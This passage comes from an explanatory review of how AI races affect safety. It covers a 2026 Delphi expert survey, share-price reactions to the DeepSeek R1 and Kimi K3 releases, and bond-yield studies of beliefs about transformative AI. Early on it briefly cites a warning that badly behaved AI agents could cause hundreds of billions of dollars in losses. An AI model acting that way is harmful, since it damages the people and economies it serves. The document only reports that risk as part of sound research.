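*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, they rated "competitive dynamics" at 3.49, level with AI that has dangerous capabilities.

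On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The damage Amodei warned of from badly behaved AI agents, hundreds of billions of dollars, could meet the second threshold without anyone dying. In a future with practical safety measures, the experts still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. They apparently thought the danger from racing could be reduced without stopping AI.

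Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies, so they don't measure how competition affects safety. The study's definition of competitive dynamics already included rapid development that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts were judging how bad this would be rather than whether competition causes it. Their answers are also not fully independent of the theory, because many of the study's co-authors served on the panel, and one co-author, The Anh Han, helped create both the race model and the laboratory experiment based on it.

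### Rivals' share prices

Share prices also reflect opinions about the effects of a new model, but investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they misjudge them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the R1 release with Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The table shows price changes from the close on the first day of each period to the close on the last.

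| Company | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.AI) | – | −35.1% |

Both models were close to the frontier, but only R1 was far cheaper than its rivals. Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about how many chips AI needs, and Kimi K3 as news that there was another good supplier. Shares fell most at Zhipu AI, which had made the best downloadable model before Kimi K3 was announced. Alibaba's shares hardly moved; it develops similar models but also has large shopping and cloud computing businesses. If this reading is right, a rival's advance most threatens companies that sell a similar product and little else.

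Taboga does not claim to have isolated the effect of either model. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Two releases are too few to average out the effects of such news.

Investors can also misread an advance. If they sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 because they expected cheap models to reduce demand for chips, they were wrong about the following year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled between April 2025 and April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion.

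Studies that cover more releases mostly compare groups of companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares that tend to move with AI news did better than other shares around 29 releases by leading developers. In *OpenAI's technological announcements*, Chou, Chen and He found that AI-related shares in Taiwan outperformed those of similar companies after OpenAI's announcements. An advance by one developer therefore seems to be good news for many companies connected with AI. But these groups are not made up of rival developers, so the results don't show how much one developer's success hurts its rivals.

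### Bond yields and transformative AI

A government bond pays the same whoever wins the AI race. If its price moves when a new model comes out, investors may be changing their minds about the whole economy. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise. In a simple version of the theory, the yield after inflation is roughly

r = ρ + 2g + d,

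where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and d is the annual chance of an event after which savings no longer matter. Human extinction would be such an event, and so would unlimited abundance. The 2 is an assumption about how much people dislike having less at one time than at another.

If investors come to expect growth of 5% a year instead of 2%, the real interest rate rises by 6 percentage points, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. If they raise their estimate of the annual chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, the rate also rises by 1 point. Expecting AI to speed up growth or to increase the risk of extinction should therefore raise yields. Greater uncertainty tends to lower them, because people save more as a precaution.

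*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around major AI model releases. A July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks.

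Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that came with a move to an earlier date in Metaculus's forecast for general AI, but showed no clear change around the 13 that came with a move to a later date. Changes as large as this fall, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, occur around randomly chosen dates less than 1% of the time, even allowing for the number of bonds tested.

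Taken literally, the theory implies that the average release lowered investors' expectations of growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of extinction or abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that estimate would total 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9%, which few of them probably did.

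Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations for lower yields. AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of what they gain, which would increase demand for safe bonds. It may threaten the incomes of people who buy bonds, even while the economy grows. Or faster growth may make it easier for the government to repay its debts. In each case, yields could fall because investors became more optimistic about AI, so the direction of the change does not show what they expect.

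*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) gives reason to doubt the result. It covers 47 releases, including 23 open models, whose weights anyone could download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. There was also no meaningful difference between releases that came with earlier forecasts and those that came with later ones. Since open and closed models use similar technology, investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how soon it will transform the economy.

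Another problem is that the releases are close together. Andrews and Farboodi count 16 release dates in 2025, each with a window of 31 trading days. The year has only about 250 trading days, so most of it lies near some release and few ordinary days are left for comparison. Their method allows for overlapping windows but assumes that the effects of different releases add up. Nvidia shares and the American market as a whole also behaved much the same around releases as around random dates. The bond evidence makes it plausible that investors take transformative AI seriously, but it doesn't support much more than that.

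### What a price reveals about motives

A change in a developer's share price shows how investors' expectations changed, if no other news explains it, but not what the developer expected or why it acted. Suppose a company's shares fall after it delays a model. Investors may react the same way whether the company is worried about safety, short of chips or disappointed with the model, because it loses sales in each case. A rise is also hard to interpret, since investors may admire the company's caution or doubt that the delay will last.

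Executives can also ignore the market. Zuckerberg kept spending after Meta's shares fell in October 2025, and Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes. Before November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so Taboga had to measure the market's reaction to Kimi K3 using contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. Their prices fell by 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, but the contracts may have had few buyers and sellers.

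### Which link each method tests

The methods test separate parts of the chain that leads from an advance to belief, and from belief to speed or safety investment.

| Method | Link it tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory AI race | Belief about a rival to safety | Players spend nothing on safety, and the expected end date is the same for all |
| Patent-race experiments | Belief about the gap or the finish to speed | No danger and no safety work |
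| Role-playing exercises | Belief to speed and to safety investment, but only as a source of ideas | No comparison group |
| Survey experiments | Belief in a race to public support for speed | Voters do not set a developer's pace |
| Delphi study | None | Experts judge the links without observing them |
| Share prices and bond yields | Advance to belief | The beliefs are investors', not developers' |

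None of these studies measured how timelines affect safety investment, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Researchers could adapt the laboratory race to test this at little cost. They could tell some pairs that their race will probably end after five rounds and others that it will probably last fifty, and let every player pay for precautions. If Han and colleagues' model is right, players in the short race will be much more careless.
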